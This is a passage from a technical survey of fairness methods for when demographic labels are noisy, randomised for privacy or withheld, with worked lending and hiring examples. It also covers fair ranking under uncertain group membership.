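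Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked what happens when the bank chooses these probabilities using noisy labels and then applies them using true ones. They proved that the gap cannot grow under two conditions:

- among people with the same true group and outcome, label errors are unrelated to the original decision
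- for each outcome, the two groups' flip rates are both below 100% and add up to at most 100%

Noise makes the original model look fairer than it is, so the method corrects too little. Suppose a model approves 60% of women who would repay and 90% of men who would repay, the two groups are equally large, and the file lists the wrong sex for 20% of each group. The measured rates are then 66% and 84%. If the bank closes the measured gap only by refusing some of the men it would have approved, it keeps 66 ÷ 84, or 79%, of the men's approvals. This lowers the men's true rate to 71%, so the true gap falls from 30 points to 11 instead of to zero.

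Awasthi and colleagues give counterexamples in which even a moderate violation of the condition on decisions, or a minimal violation of the condition on flip rates, makes the gap larger than in the original model.

Awasthi and colleagues also tried the method with errors from a real classifier. Using survey records of 1,885 people, they predicted whether each person had used a drug in the past decade. A second model predicted the person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, post-processing with the predicted genders reduced the gap among users from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the gap among non-users from 10.6 to 6.5. The error in predicting drug use rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, and with the true genders it rose to 35.2%. But for cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute such exceptions to the limited sample.

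Changing group labels only for people whose outcome the original model had predicted wrongly gave much worse results. On census income data, the gap "explodes" even at a moderate level of noise. This matters for a lender because unusual applicants may be harder to classify both by race and by ability to repay.

Another limitation is that the method needs true labels at the time of decision. An employer may be able to check a candidate's sex, but a bank that only has guesses about race would have to apply the correction to those guesses, and the proof does not cover that case.

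### Training for the worst case

If the bank does not know how errors relate to its decisions, it can require fairness under every pattern of errors it considers possible. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) first calculated how far a model trained on noisy labels can exceed a fairness limit. Suppose errors affect 10% of a group's members but leave the recorded group the same size. A model that satisfies a limit on the recorded group's rate can then exceed that limit by at most 10 percentage points for the true group, even when errors depend on features or outcomes.

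The assumption about size matters. In the bank's file of 1,000 applicants, 10% of Black applicants have the wrong label, but 31% of those recorded as Black are not Black, because the errors increase the recorded group from 200 people to 260. The possible harm is therefore closer to 31 points than to 10.

Wang and colleagues proposed two training methods. One, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), needs only an upper limit on the share of people in each recorded group who don't belong to it. It trains the model to be fair even under the worst pattern of errors within that limit, but this means guarding against many patterns that are very unlikely.

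The other method, soft assignment, turns the bounds of Kallus and colleagues into a training constraint. If a separate dataset shows that 69% of the people recorded as Black are Black, the model must be fair for every possible way that 69% could be split between approvals and refusals. The recorded groups can even be based on a different attribute from the true ones, such as country of residence instead of language spoken at home.

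Any model that meets either method's constraints is fair to the true groups, provided that the limit or the separate dataset is correct. For soft assignment, Wang and colleagues also proved that an ideal algorithm finds a nearly optimal model, but this algorithm has to solve a problem that may be computationally intractable. The practical version they tested is not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal model.

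They simulated random errors in 10% to 50% of group labels on census income data with three racial groups and on Taiwanese credit-card data with three levels of education. On average, DRO and soft assignment both met the fairness constraints for the true groups at every noise level, while training on the noisy labels alone violated them more as noise increased. DRO generally had a higher error rate than soft assignment, and both had higher error rates than training on the noisy labels alone.

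There was little unfairness to remove in these tasks. Without any fairness constraint, the models exceeded the permitted gap by only 2.3 points on the income data and 2.6 on the credit data. With true group labels, meeting the constraints raised the error rate on the income data from 14.5% to 14.6% and left it unchanged on the credit data. Almost all of the additional errors under noise therefore came from not knowing who belonged to which group.

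### Resampling the labels

The methods so far work only with categories. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (Shah, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that also works for continuous attributes, such as age, and for numerical predictions. It measures unfairness with the χ² divergence, as Mary and colleagues did.

The starting point was an experiment on census income data in which fewer than 1% of people had a recorded sensitive attribute. A model trained to be fair on those people stayed above a certain level of unfairness on the whole dataset, however strict the fairness limit was in training. With so few group labels, a model can look fair in the sample by chance.

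Their algorithm, Bootstrap-S, draws S random subsamples from the available labels, where S is the number of subsamples, and requires the model to meet the fairness limit in every one. A model that meets the limit only because of a few people in the data is likely to miss it in some subsamples. Shah and colleagues report that models trained this way were about as fair as models trained with all the true attributes, and still predicted well.

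The justification comes from a simpler case in which all variables have a joint normal distribution. Fair training then means choosing a direction in feature space that is strongly related to the outcome but only weakly to the sensitive attribute. If the bank knows the attribute's direction only approximately, it can require a weak relationship with every direction within the margin of error. This gives a strict guarantee of fairness. Sometimes the best direction for prediction already meets the stricter requirement, so adding it doesn't reduce accuracy.

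Resampling is better suited to missing labels than to wrong ones. If a file lists 20% of Black applicants as non-Black, most random subsamples of it will mislabel about the same share. The extra constraints make the model more conservative, but they contain no information about the direction or size of a systematic error.

### Designing the proxy for the training

One can also build a better proxy instead of making training tolerate a poor one. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, consider an organisation that has true group labels and wants to give others a proxy to use in training. The proxy is a number calculated from each person's other features, and the users take its values as S in the weighted definition.

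For this to work, the proxy must be right on average in every set of people that a user's model might approve, though it need not identify individuals correctly. This property is called multiaccuracy. For example, if a model would approve 500 people, of whom 100 are Black, the proxy values of those 500 must add up to about 100. A proxy of 0.2 for everyone would meet this requirement for that model, but not for one that approved 500 people of whom only 50 were Black.

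If, for every model a user might choose, each group's proxy rate is within 2 percentage points of its true rate, then two groups with equal proxy rates have true rates within 4 points of each other. The user can then search among those models without exploiting the proxy's errors. Requiring the proxy to be accurate for all of these models is stronger than requiring it for one existing model, because training can change who gets approved.

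As shown earlier, p is a perfect proxy for demographic parity if it is calculated from every feature the users' models can use. The same proxy is perfect for standards based on prediction errors if outcomes are unrelated to race among people with the same features. Otherwise, the proxy must also be right on average among the people each model gets wrong. Who those people are depends on the outcome the user wants to predict, so Diana and colleagues train the proxy on either a sample of likely prediction tasks or a family of them.

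The approach still requires true labels, but another organisation must have them. That organisation's data must also resemble the users' applicants, and the guarantee covers only models in the family the organisation considered.

### How the methods compare

Celis and colleagues compared their corrected constraints with three of the earlier methods. The table shows their results for predicting high incomes in census data, with 30% of women recorded as men and 10% of men recorded as women. A ratio of 1 means that women and men received positive predictions at the same rate.

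| Method | Accuracy | Lower positive rate ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Constraint on noisy labels | 76% | 0.68 |
| Lamy and colleagues, loosest setting | 78% | 0.69 |
| Lamy and colleagues, strictest setting | 35% | 0.99 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | 77% | 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues, soft assignment | 70% | 0.73 |
| Celis and colleagues, target of 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 |
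| Celis and colleagues, target of 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

The corrected constraints appear to offer the best compromise, but several of the fairer models were no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right 76% of the time because only 24% of people in the data have high incomes. The methods of Awasthi and Wang also did not aim to equalise that ratio. They scored 0.89 and 0.76 on the ratio of false positive rates, which was closer to their aims, against 0.91 for the corrected constraints. Celis and colleagues also say they measured fairness on a noisy version of the test data, which would tend to make the remaining gaps look smaller.

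Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, ran a broader comparison of 14 methods:

- two ordinary models without fairness constraints
- seven standard fairness methods that trust the labels
- three noise-tolerant methods, including both of Wang and colleagues' methods
- two methods that never see the sensitive attribute

Ghosh and colleagues tested the methods on predicting public health insurance coverage, employment, law school admission and hospital readmission. They reversed each person's recorded sex with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, trained every method ten times at each probability, and measured fairness with the true labels.

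Four methods did well throughout. Two were standard methods, a simple reweighting of the training data and an algorithm that turns fair training into a series of ordinary training problems. One was a noise-tolerant method designed for deliberately randomised labels. The last, adversarially reweighted learning, does not use the sensitive attribute. It trains a second network to find regions of the data where the model makes many errors, then gives those regions more weight. On three of the four tasks, it was about as fair as methods that had access to data on sex.

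Despite their guarantees, neither of Wang and colleagues' methods was a good practical choice in this test. Both had poor accuracy on all four datasets once noise was added, and soft assignment was also unstable and sometimes unfair.

The shrinkage formula predicts much of the robustness to noise that surprised Ghosh and colleagues when they tested standard methods. The errors were random, and most of the methods aimed for a gap of zero, which carries over to the true groups. Even a flip rate of 90% does such a method little harm, because it mostly swaps the names of the two groups.

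At a flip rate of 50%, the labels are random. Most methods still had roughly equal odds at this level, so their fairness cannot have come from the labels. Without noise, the ordinary models were already roughly fair on two of the datasets. They also used sex as an input, which the two successful standard methods did not need for their decisions, and the study did not include an ordinary model trained without it. Some of the apparent benefit of the fairness methods may therefore come from leaving sex out.

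The fairness measure could also hide disparities because it averages the signed differences in true positive rates and false positive rates. A model whose true positive rate is 10 points higher for women than for men, and whose false positive rate is 10 points lower, would score zero, the score for perfect fairness.

### Finding the error rates

Tightening a tolerance or correcting a constraint requires error rates, which are usually estimated by comparing recorded labels with true ones for a sample of people. Suppose the bank checks 100 people it recorded as Black and finds that 31 are not. The margin of error on that 31% is about 9 points, so even if β is known exactly, a measured gap of 20 points could correspond to a true gap of anywhere from 26 to 35 points.

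Lamy and colleagues point to algorithms that estimate error rates from noisy data alone. These rely on assumptions about how groups and features are related, for example that some combinations of features occur in only one group, which a bank cannot check without true labels.

Error rates from another dataset may not apply either. With flip rates of 10%, α is 0.31 if a fifth of applicants are Black but only 0.10 if half are. Flip rates are therefore safer to transfer than α and β, as long as the same process produced the labels. Celis and colleagues show that errors in estimating the flip rates weaken their fairness guarantee roughly in proportion to their size.

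Their main theorem also assumes that more than half of each group has the correct label. BISG's most likely labels violate this assumption for the "Other" category, where almost every label is wrong. A more general version of the theorem requires only that the equations have a unique solution. But when the recorded label gives almost no information about a group, very small errors in the flip rates produce very large errors in the corrected rates.

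Average error rates are not enough if the errors also vary with income or neighbourhood, as BISG's do. Celis and Ghosh did not test this in their comparisons, since both flipped labels at random. A bank with true labels for a small sample can use the covariance constraints of Elzayn and colleagues, which do not assume random errors.

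## What happens when group membership is randomised or withheld for privacy?

Some label errors are introduced deliberately to protect privacy. For example, a bank can let applicants change their race labels at random before reporting them. The bank then knows the exact error rate, and the errors are unrelated to income, address or repayment, so the shrinkage formula from the previous section holds by design.

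### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomised response, in 1965 for survey questions that people may not want to answer truthfully. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) gives the example of a question about illegal drugs.

Suppose each applicant tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the applicant reports the truth. If it lands tails, the applicant tosses again and reports "Black" for one result and "not Black" for the other. Each report is then true with probability 0.75, and any applicant can attribute their answer to the coin.

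Local differential privacy puts a number on this protection. It requires, for every possible report r and every pair of groups a and a′,

P(report r | A = a) ≤ e^ε × P(report r | A = a′)

A smaller ε means more privacy. In the coin example, Black applicants report "Black" with probability 0.75 and others report it with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 20% of applicants are Black, someone who reports "Black" has a 43% chance of being Black, and someone who reports "not Black" has an 8% chance.

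With k categories, the probability of reporting the true one is

e^ε ÷ (k − 1 + e^ε)

and the probability of reporting any particular other category is 1 ÷ (k − 1 + e^ε). With five racial groups and ε = ln 3, only 43% of people report their true group. Raising this to 75% would take an ε of about 2.5, which allows a ratio of 12 instead of 3.

The values of ε add up when a person answers several questions, or answers the same question again with new coin tosses. Two answers at ε = ln 3 each allow a ratio of 9. The guarantee covers only the reported label, so a bank that knows an applicant's surname and address can still use them to estimate the applicant's race.

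### Recovering the true gap

Suppose a bank approves 50% of its Black applicants and 70% of the others, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the two groups are equally large and 75% of the recorded group labels are correct in each, a quarter of each recorded group belongs to the other group. The recorded groups then have approval rates of 55% and 65%, so the measured gap is 10 points.

The gap shrinks further when one group is small. The table shows the expected numbers if 200 of 1,000 applicants are Black.

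| Recorded group | Black applicants | Others | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 150 | 200 | 215 | 61.4% |
| Not Black | 50 | 600 | 445 | 68.5% |

The measured gap is now only 7 points, but the bank knows the flipping rate, so it can recover the true gap as Celis and colleagues do. If B is the number of approved Black applicants, then 660 − B of the 660 approved applicants are not Black, and

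0.75 B + 0.25 (660 − B) = 215

The solution is B = 100, so the approval rate is 50% for the 200 Black applicants and 70% (560 approvals) for the 800 other applicants.

In a real sample, the numbers of flipped labels vary by chance, and the correction magnifies this variation. The table shows the 95% margin of error for the recovered gap, in percentage points, with 1,000 applicants and known group sizes.

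| ε | True reports | Equal groups | 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 100% | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 9 |
| 1.1 (ln 3) | 75% | 12 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 122 | 184 |

With equal groups and ε = ln 3, the bank needs about four times as many applicants as it would with true labels. When ε is small, halving it doubles the margin of error, which takes four times as many applicants to offset.

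### Training a fair model from randomised labels

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, showed how to train a fair model from randomised group labels. They proved that if a model does not use the randomised label as an input, it satisfies a fairness criterion exactly on the recorded groups if and only if it does so on the true groups. This holds for any number of groups, and for demographic parity, equalised odds, equal accuracy and equal false discovery rates.

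Exact equality is hard to achieve in training, however, and a small gap between recorded groups can hide a larger one between true groups. Mozannar and colleagues therefore use two steps, each with half of the data:

1. Train a model that ignores the label and approximately satisfies equalised odds between the recorded groups.
2. Adjust its decisions with each applicant's randomised label, using the known flipping rate to satisfy equalised odds between the true groups.

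The adjustment resembles the post-processing method that Awasthi and colleagues studied, but it never needs anyone's true label, even at the time of decision.

This means the bank must refuse more people who would repay to make the groups equal. Suppose the model from step 1 approves 60% of women who would repay and 90% of men who would repay. With true labels, the bank could close the gap by refusing a third of the men it would have approved, leaving both groups at 60%. With labels that are true 75% of the time, refusals aimed at people recorded as men also affect a quarter of the women. To close the gap through such refusals alone, the bank can keep only 43% of the approvals for people recorded as men, which leaves both groups at 51%. If ε were below 0.4, no policy of selective refusals could close the gap without refusing everyone.

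The theoretical guarantee says that, with high probability, the remaining disparity is at most a constant times

C² ÷ (m² √n), where C = (k − 2 + e^ε) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

Here n is the number of people and m is the share of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. The constant C grows with the number of groups, k. At ε = ln 3, C is 1.5 for two groups and 3 for five. If C doubles, the bound requires 16 times as many people.

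The bound is very pessimistic. Mozannar and colleagues give a similar one for auditing an existing model. With two groups, ε = ln 3 and m = 0.1, their bound guarantees an error of at most 5 points (with 95% confidence) only if the sample includes at least about 930 million people. The margins of error above suggest that several thousand people would be enough to measure demographic parity that precisely in groups of equal size.

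After step 1 alone, the accuracy guarantee does not depend on ε, but the fairness guarantee depends on both ε and the complexity of the model. Step 2 makes the fairness guarantee independent of complexity, but the accuracy guarantee then weakens as ε falls. In a test on census income data, the two-step model had a smaller disparity between women and men than the step 1 model at every privacy level, but was less accurate. When privacy was strong, the constraint in step 1 had almost no effect, because randomisation had already made the recorded groups look similar.

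### Does randomising labels make a model fairer?

Several papers report that randomising group labels improves fairness. If they measure the gap between recorded groups, the improvement is only an artefact of the randomisation. Suppose the bank's model does not use race. Randomising the labels changes none of its decisions, so the true gap stays at 20 points even though the gap between recorded groups is 7.

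The true gap can change if the model uses the group label as an input. Randomising the group labels in the training data makes them less useful for prediction, so the model relies on them less. Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, analysed this effect for an idealised model that predicts whichever outcome is more common in the training data for each combination of features and recorded group. They tested the model with true group labels.

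Among people with the same features, randomising group membership can reduce or remove a gap between groups, but provably cannot reverse it. The same is true of the overall gap if the features are unrelated to group and the same group is at a disadvantage at every value of the features.

When the features are proxies for group, the overall gap can reverse and even grow. The table illustrates this with one of their artificial datasets, scaled to 500 men and 500 women, with loan repayment as the outcome. Applicants differ only in a credit rating, and each entry gives the number who would repay out of the total.

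| Credit rating | Men | Women | Trained on true labels | Trained on heavily randomised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 of 270 | 0 of 30 | Refuse everyone | Refuse everyone |
| Middle | 170 of 200 | 170 of 440 | Approve men only | Approve everyone |
| High | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | Approve everyone | Approve everyone |

With true labels, the model approves 46% of men and 6% of women. If fewer than 58% of the training labels are true, the model no longer distinguishes women with a middle rating from men with that rating, although the women repay less often. It then approves everyone with a middle rating, because 340 of those 640 people would repay. The approval rate for men stays at 46%, but the rate for women rises to 94%, so a 40-point gap in favour of men becomes a 48-point gap in favour of women. In simulations, Makhlouf and colleagues measured gaps of 39 and 46 points.

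Real datasets showed smaller and mostly favourable changes. In the COMPAS data, the gap between Black and other defendants in predictions of low risk fell from 21 to 15 points because the model rated fewer of the other defendants as low risk, while the rate for Black defendants did not change. In law school data, the racial gap in predicted bar exam passes fell from 13 to 9 points. Results on German credit data were unstable because women were at a disadvantage among applicants with one kind of credit history, while men were at a disadvantage among the rest.

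Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) had earlier found a similar pattern in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*. They randomised four attributes at once in the training data and tested the models on true values. On census income data, the gap between men and women in positive predictions fell from 37 to about 34 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 1%. But when the task was to predict public health insurance coverage in Texas, the difference in accuracy between people with and without a disability grew from 17 to 30 percentage points.

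Randomisation did reduce the true gap in these experiments, but the results do not show that it is a good way to do so. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that setting ε to zero is equivalent to deleting the attribute. Neither set of experiments included a model trained without the attribute, so deleting it might have reduced the gap just as much. A lender whose model already excludes race would get no such benefit from randomisation.

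### The optimal mechanism

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the randomisation that reduces unfairness most at a given ε. They measured unfairness as the gap in outcomes between the recorded groups in the training data, such as the difference in repayment rates.

Tossing a coin for everyone would reduce this gap to zero and satisfy any privacy requirement, but the labels would be useless. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh exclude this solution by requiring a mechanism whose privacy level is exactly ε. For two groups, they derive a simple answer:

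- members of the larger group report their true group with probability 1/2
- members of the smaller group report their true group with probability 1 − e^(−ε) ÷ 2

At ε = ln 3, the second probability is 83%. If 20% of people belong to the smaller group and the true gap in outcomes is 20 points, the gap between recorded groups is 4.3 points, compared with 7 under ordinary randomised response. But the file places 57% of people in the smaller group. The labels are also less useful for an audit, because the margin of error for the recovered approval gap rises from 18 to 27 points for the bank with 1,000 applicants.

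A theorem is meant to connect the smaller gap in the data to fairer decisions. It considers models that approve the same share of people as have a positive outcome, and that no other such model beats on both accuracy and fairness. For these models,

gap in approvals = gap in outcomes − error rate ÷ c

where c is twice the product of the two groups' shares. If two datasets have the same group shares and two such models have the same accuracy, the model trained on the dataset with the smaller gap in outcomes therefore has the smaller gap in approvals.

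This does not establish that the mechanism helps the true groups. The theorem assumes that the group shares stay the same, but the optimal mechanism always changes them, as in the move from 20% to 57%. It also assumes equal accuracy, which the mechanism does not ensure. Most importantly, it measures the gap between groups as they are labelled in the training data. Randomising those labels would shrink this gap even if the model treated everyone as before.

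The experiments are better evidence because Ghoukasian and Asoodeh tested their models on true labels. On law school data, with sex as the attribute, their mechanism nearly halved the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity at higher values of ε, with little change in accuracy. On census income data, the gaps fell by at least 2%.

They also compared the mechanism, at ε = 1, with FairProjection, which adjusts a finished model to meet a chosen fairness limit.

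| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Average gap in equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, FairProjection | 86.1% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Census income, optimal mechanism | 86.1% | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, FairProjection | 68.1% | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| COMPAS, optimal mechanism | 68.1% | 24.3 | 20.2 |

The optimal mechanism did slightly better than FairProjection at the same accuracy, but FairProjection can reduce the gap further if the user accepts lower accuracy. A gap of 24 points on COMPAS is still large. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also compared the mechanism with FairBalance, which reweights the training data. The mechanism was more accurate on two of three datasets and had similar accuracy on the third, but the fairness results were mixed.

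The advantage over ordinary randomised response was greatest when ε was high. This fits the explanation that the models became fairer by relying less on the label. As ε rises, ordinary randomised response leaves more of the true labels unchanged, but the optimal mechanism still replaces the larger group's labels with coin tosses. These comparisons also did not include a model trained without the attribute.

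### When privacy noise helps or harms

Randomising the label at the time of decision gives a stronger guarantee than randomising it in training. If two people have the same features, and the system receives only those features and a randomised label, the probability of any decision can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a bound on how unequally a system distributes benefits or burdens.

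They tested it on a simulated robot that used older OpenAI models to choose which of two personnel officers, whose offices were equally far away, should receive a confidential document. Given each officer's name, age and background, the models consistently chose Mary, aged 55, over Tom, aged 25. When these details were randomised, the choices moved closer to an even split as ε fell.

The bound is loose at moderate levels of privacy, since ε = ln 3 still allows one group an approval rate three times the other's. It also assumes that the other features are unrelated to group, which is rarely true of loan applications. Liu and colleagues add that protecting the other features with noise can make decisions less fair.

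In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied noise in the features in more detail. They trained a separate classifier for each group and used Chernoff information to measure how easily it could separate positive from negative cases. Chernoff information is higher when separation is easier, so the group with the lower value will tend to have more errors.

They proved that, for normally distributed features, noise can increase this difference, reduce it steadily, or quickly reduce it to zero. Noise most harms a group whose values lie close together. In one example, that group was already harder to classify, and noise with a variance of 1 increased the difference from 1.3 to 3.9. In another, that group was easier to classify, and the same noise reduced the difference from 11.1 to 0.3.

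On six numerical features from census income data, noise had almost no effect on the difference. Nichani and colleagues added noise to features, not group labels, so their results do not contradict the experiments on randomised labels. They do show that privacy does not always help fairness or always harm it.

### Private training of the whole model

In central differential privacy, by contrast, a trusted organisation holds the true data and adds noise to its statistics or to the training of the whole model, which can harm small groups. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) estimates that the noise adds a typical error of about √2 ÷ (ε × group size) to a group's rate. At ε = 0.1, this is 14 percentage points for a group of 100 people but only 0.14 for a group of 10,000. Arcolezi and colleagues cite experiments in which private training reduced accuracy more for the disadvantaged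 group, and later work in which the effect on fairness was negligible once researchers retuned the training settings for the private model. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents centrally private methods for equalised odds and finds that the trade-offs can be milder if the model may use group membership when it makes decisions. For auditing, the trusted organisation can calculate a result from the true labels and add noise only once. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) does this for several measures of unfairness in a dataset.

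### Using labels that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Some versions calculate with encrypted values, while others split each value into random pieces.

Suppose a bank and an independent auditor want to count approved Black applicants. Each Black applicant reports a 1 and everyone else reports a 0, split into two numbers between 0 and 9,999. Sums start again from 0 after 9,999. To report a 1, an applicant might give 6,173 to the bank and 3,828 to the auditor, which add up to 10,001 and so count as 1. The applicant chooses the bank's number at random, so neither number alone reveals anything about race. The bank and the auditor each add up the numbers from all approved applicants, then combine their totals. In the earlier example, the result is exactly 100, the number of approved Black applicants.

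More elaborate calculations can train a model under a fairness constraint. Mozannar and colleagues credit work from 2018 with the first proposal to do this without disclosing anyone's protected attributes. They also repeat an objection by Jagielski and colleagues that the finished model may still leak information about individuals. Simple counts can leak information too, because if the bank requests the count with and without one applicant, it can work out that applicant's label from the difference.

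Randomised response protects against this, because even the bank's complete file contains only randomised labels. It also protects people if the bank and the auditor work together or a hacker steals both sets of data, whereas splitting the labels fails in both cases. The table compares the methods for the 1,000 applicants, 20% of whom are Black. Group sizes are known, and the methods that add noise use ε = ln 3.

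| Method | Who can see true labels | Can results reveal a label? | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Nobody | Only within the limit set by ε | 18 points |
| Central differential privacy | The trusted organisation | Only within the limit set by ε | About 8 points |
| Secure computation | Nobody, unless the parties combine their data | Yes | 8 points |

Several parties could also use secure computation to calculate the result and add noise before anyone sees it. This would keep most of the accuracy of central privacy while reducing the need to trust one organisation, but it requires more complicated software, and the parties must not collude.

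None of these methods helps if people refuse to give their race. Mozannar and colleagues show that the labels of those who do answer are enough if, within each true group, the choice to answer is unrelated to the decision. For equalised odds, the two must be unrelated among people with the same group and outcome. Suppose 80 of 100 approved Black applicants answer, but only 40 of 100 rejected Black applicants do. The approval rate among those who answer is then 67% instead of 50%. Neither encryption nor a correction for known flipping rates would remove that error.

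## Do these definitions carry over to rankings, clusters and generated images?

A loan decision concerns one applicant, so a bank can estimate how it treats a group by adding up individual probabilities. But the fairness of a shortlist depends on the combination of people on it, which individual probabilities do not determine.

Suppose an employer shortlists two people, each with a 0.5 probability of being a woman. If their genders are independent, there is a 50% chance that the shortlist contains one woman and one man. That chance is zero if they are identical twins, and 100% if the employer knows that exactly one of them is a woman. Each person's probability is 0.5 and the expected number of women is one in all three cases, so calculating the probability of a particular mix requires an assumption about how the two people's genders are related.

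### Ranking people of known age

Even when people's ages are recorded correctly, most fair-ranking methods need to group them into categories. For example, a method might require a minimum number of people from each group in the top ten. *Fair Bubble Sort*, by Ferrara and colleagues, avoids age bands by comparing people in pairs. It defines a ranking as fair if, in a randomly chosen pair, the older person is equally likely to be ranked above or below the younger one.

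Let C be the number of pairs in which the older person is lower in the ranking, and D the number in which the older person is higher. The Kendall correlation between position and age is

τ = (C − D) ÷ (number of pairs)

and Continuous Pairwise Parity (CPP) is 1 − |τ|. It is 1 for a fair ranking and 0 when the ranking follows age exactly, in either direction.

The algorithm, also called Fair Bubble Sort, starts with people ranked by score. If C is larger than D, it finds the adjacent pairs in which the younger person ranks above the older one, and swaps the pair with the closest scores. It repeats this until CPP reaches the user's chosen level.

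Suppose five job applicants aged 30, 25, 45, 40 and 60 have scores of 90, 88, 80, 75 and 71.

| Step | Ages, best position first | C | D | CPP | Score gap of the swapped pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 25, 45, 40, 60 | 8 | 2 | 0.4 | |
| 1 | 30, 25, 45, 60, 40 | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 30, 45, 25, 60, 40 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 45, 30, 25, 60, 40 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |

At the start, the algorithm could swap the 25-year-old with the 45-year-old or the 40-year-old with the 60-year-old. It swaps the second pair because their scores differ by only 4 points. The score differences for the three swaps add up to 22 points, the lowest possible total for these five people.

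Swapping two neighbours reverses only one pair, so it changes C − D by 2. No method can therefore reach the target by reversing fewer pairs than the algorithm does, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is optimal when all reversals are weighted equally.

The algorithm is not always optimal when the cost is the score gap. Suppose four people score 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each is older than the one above. The algorithm swaps the top two, then the bottom two, then the people who scored 4 and 1, for a total cost of 5. Reversing the order of the top three people would also give a CPP of 1, at a cost of 4. Ferrara and colleagues exhaustively checked 699,282 small cases, and the algorithm's cost was never more than 1.46 times the minimum. They conjecture that it is always less than twice the minimum when scores are evenly spaced, but have proved this only for a special case.

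The running time depends mainly on the number of swaps. A list of 10,000 people needs about 25 million swaps in the worst case, and the time per swap grows at most logarithmically with the length of the list.

### Comparison with age bands

Ferrara and colleagues compared the algorithm with methods that divide the sensitive attribute into two to ten bands. The attribute was age in two of their four datasets, university grades in one and local poverty in the other. On all four, their algorithm reached the same CPP as the other methods with smaller score gaps.

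This comparison favours their algorithm, because it is designed to optimise CPP and score gaps. They also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for the original ranking. At the CPP of the fairest banded ranking, the top ten on the COMPAS data scored 0.89 with Fair Bubble Sort and 1.00 with bands. On the crime data, the figures were 0.83 and 0.94. A variant that penalises swaps near the top more heavily scored 1.00 on every dataset, so it is the better choice for an employer who interviews only the first few people.

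### What pairwise parity misses

Like zero covariance, CPP can miss a disadvantage shared by the youngest and the oldest people. Suppose an employer ranks five applicants aged 40, 50, 30, 20 and 60, from first to last. The older person ranks lower in five of the ten pairs and higher in the other five, so CPP is 1 and the algorithm leaves the ranking unchanged. If the employer interviews the top three, it excludes both the youngest and the oldest applicant.

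CPP can also be close to 1 when a small group is at the bottom of the list. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people belong to a group (S = 1) and occupy the last 10 places. Only 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs contain one member and one non-member, and pairs with equal S count as neither C nor D. CPP is therefore 0.98, although every member ranks below every non-member. For groups, dividing by the number of mixed pairs is more informative, and gives a correlation of 1 here.

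### Measuring a ranking with unreliable labels

Errors in group labels can hide a disparity in a ranking, as they can in approval rates. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, give the example of a recruiting tool that ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair, so both men are above both women. If a classifier labels Charles as female and Clair as male, the order becomes man, woman, woman, man and looks perfectly balanced.

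Recorded labels and scores alone are provably not enough to distinguish a fair ranking from a maximally unfair one. Suppose an employer ranks people whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the recorded group label is 1 for everyone who scores at least 1 and 0 for everyone else. If the labels are correct, every member of one group ranks above every member of the other. But if true membership is a coin toss unrelated to the score, the ranking is fair. The employer sees the same data in both cases.

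Measurement is possible under either of two assumptions, which also underlie the linear and weighted estimators. Either the score is unrelated to the recorded label among people in the same true group, or the score is unrelated to the true group among people with the same recorded label.

Which of the two assumptions holds determines whether the correction makes the gap larger or smaller. Suppose 20% of people belong to a group and 10% of labels are wrong in each group. In pairs with one recorded member and one recorded non-member, the non-member ranks higher 60% of the time and the member 40%, a gap of 20 points. Under the first assumption, label errors have shrunk the gap, so the true gap is 20 × 1.5, or 30 points. Under the second, the true gap is 20 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1), or 16 points.

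Ghazimatin and colleagues tested the first correction on authors ranked by number of fans and footballers ranked by market value. They inferred the authors' gender from first names with 90% accuracy and the footballers' nationality from surnames with 77% accuracy. The correction made the fairness estimates much more accurate on both datasets.

The second correction was tested on ranking models built to fit its assumption, with the recorded label and the features least related to the true group as inputs. Correction usually helped, but it did poorly on a small dataset when the measure covered only the top tenth of the list. These tests show that the formulas work when their assumptions roughly hold.

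### Building a ranking from probabilities

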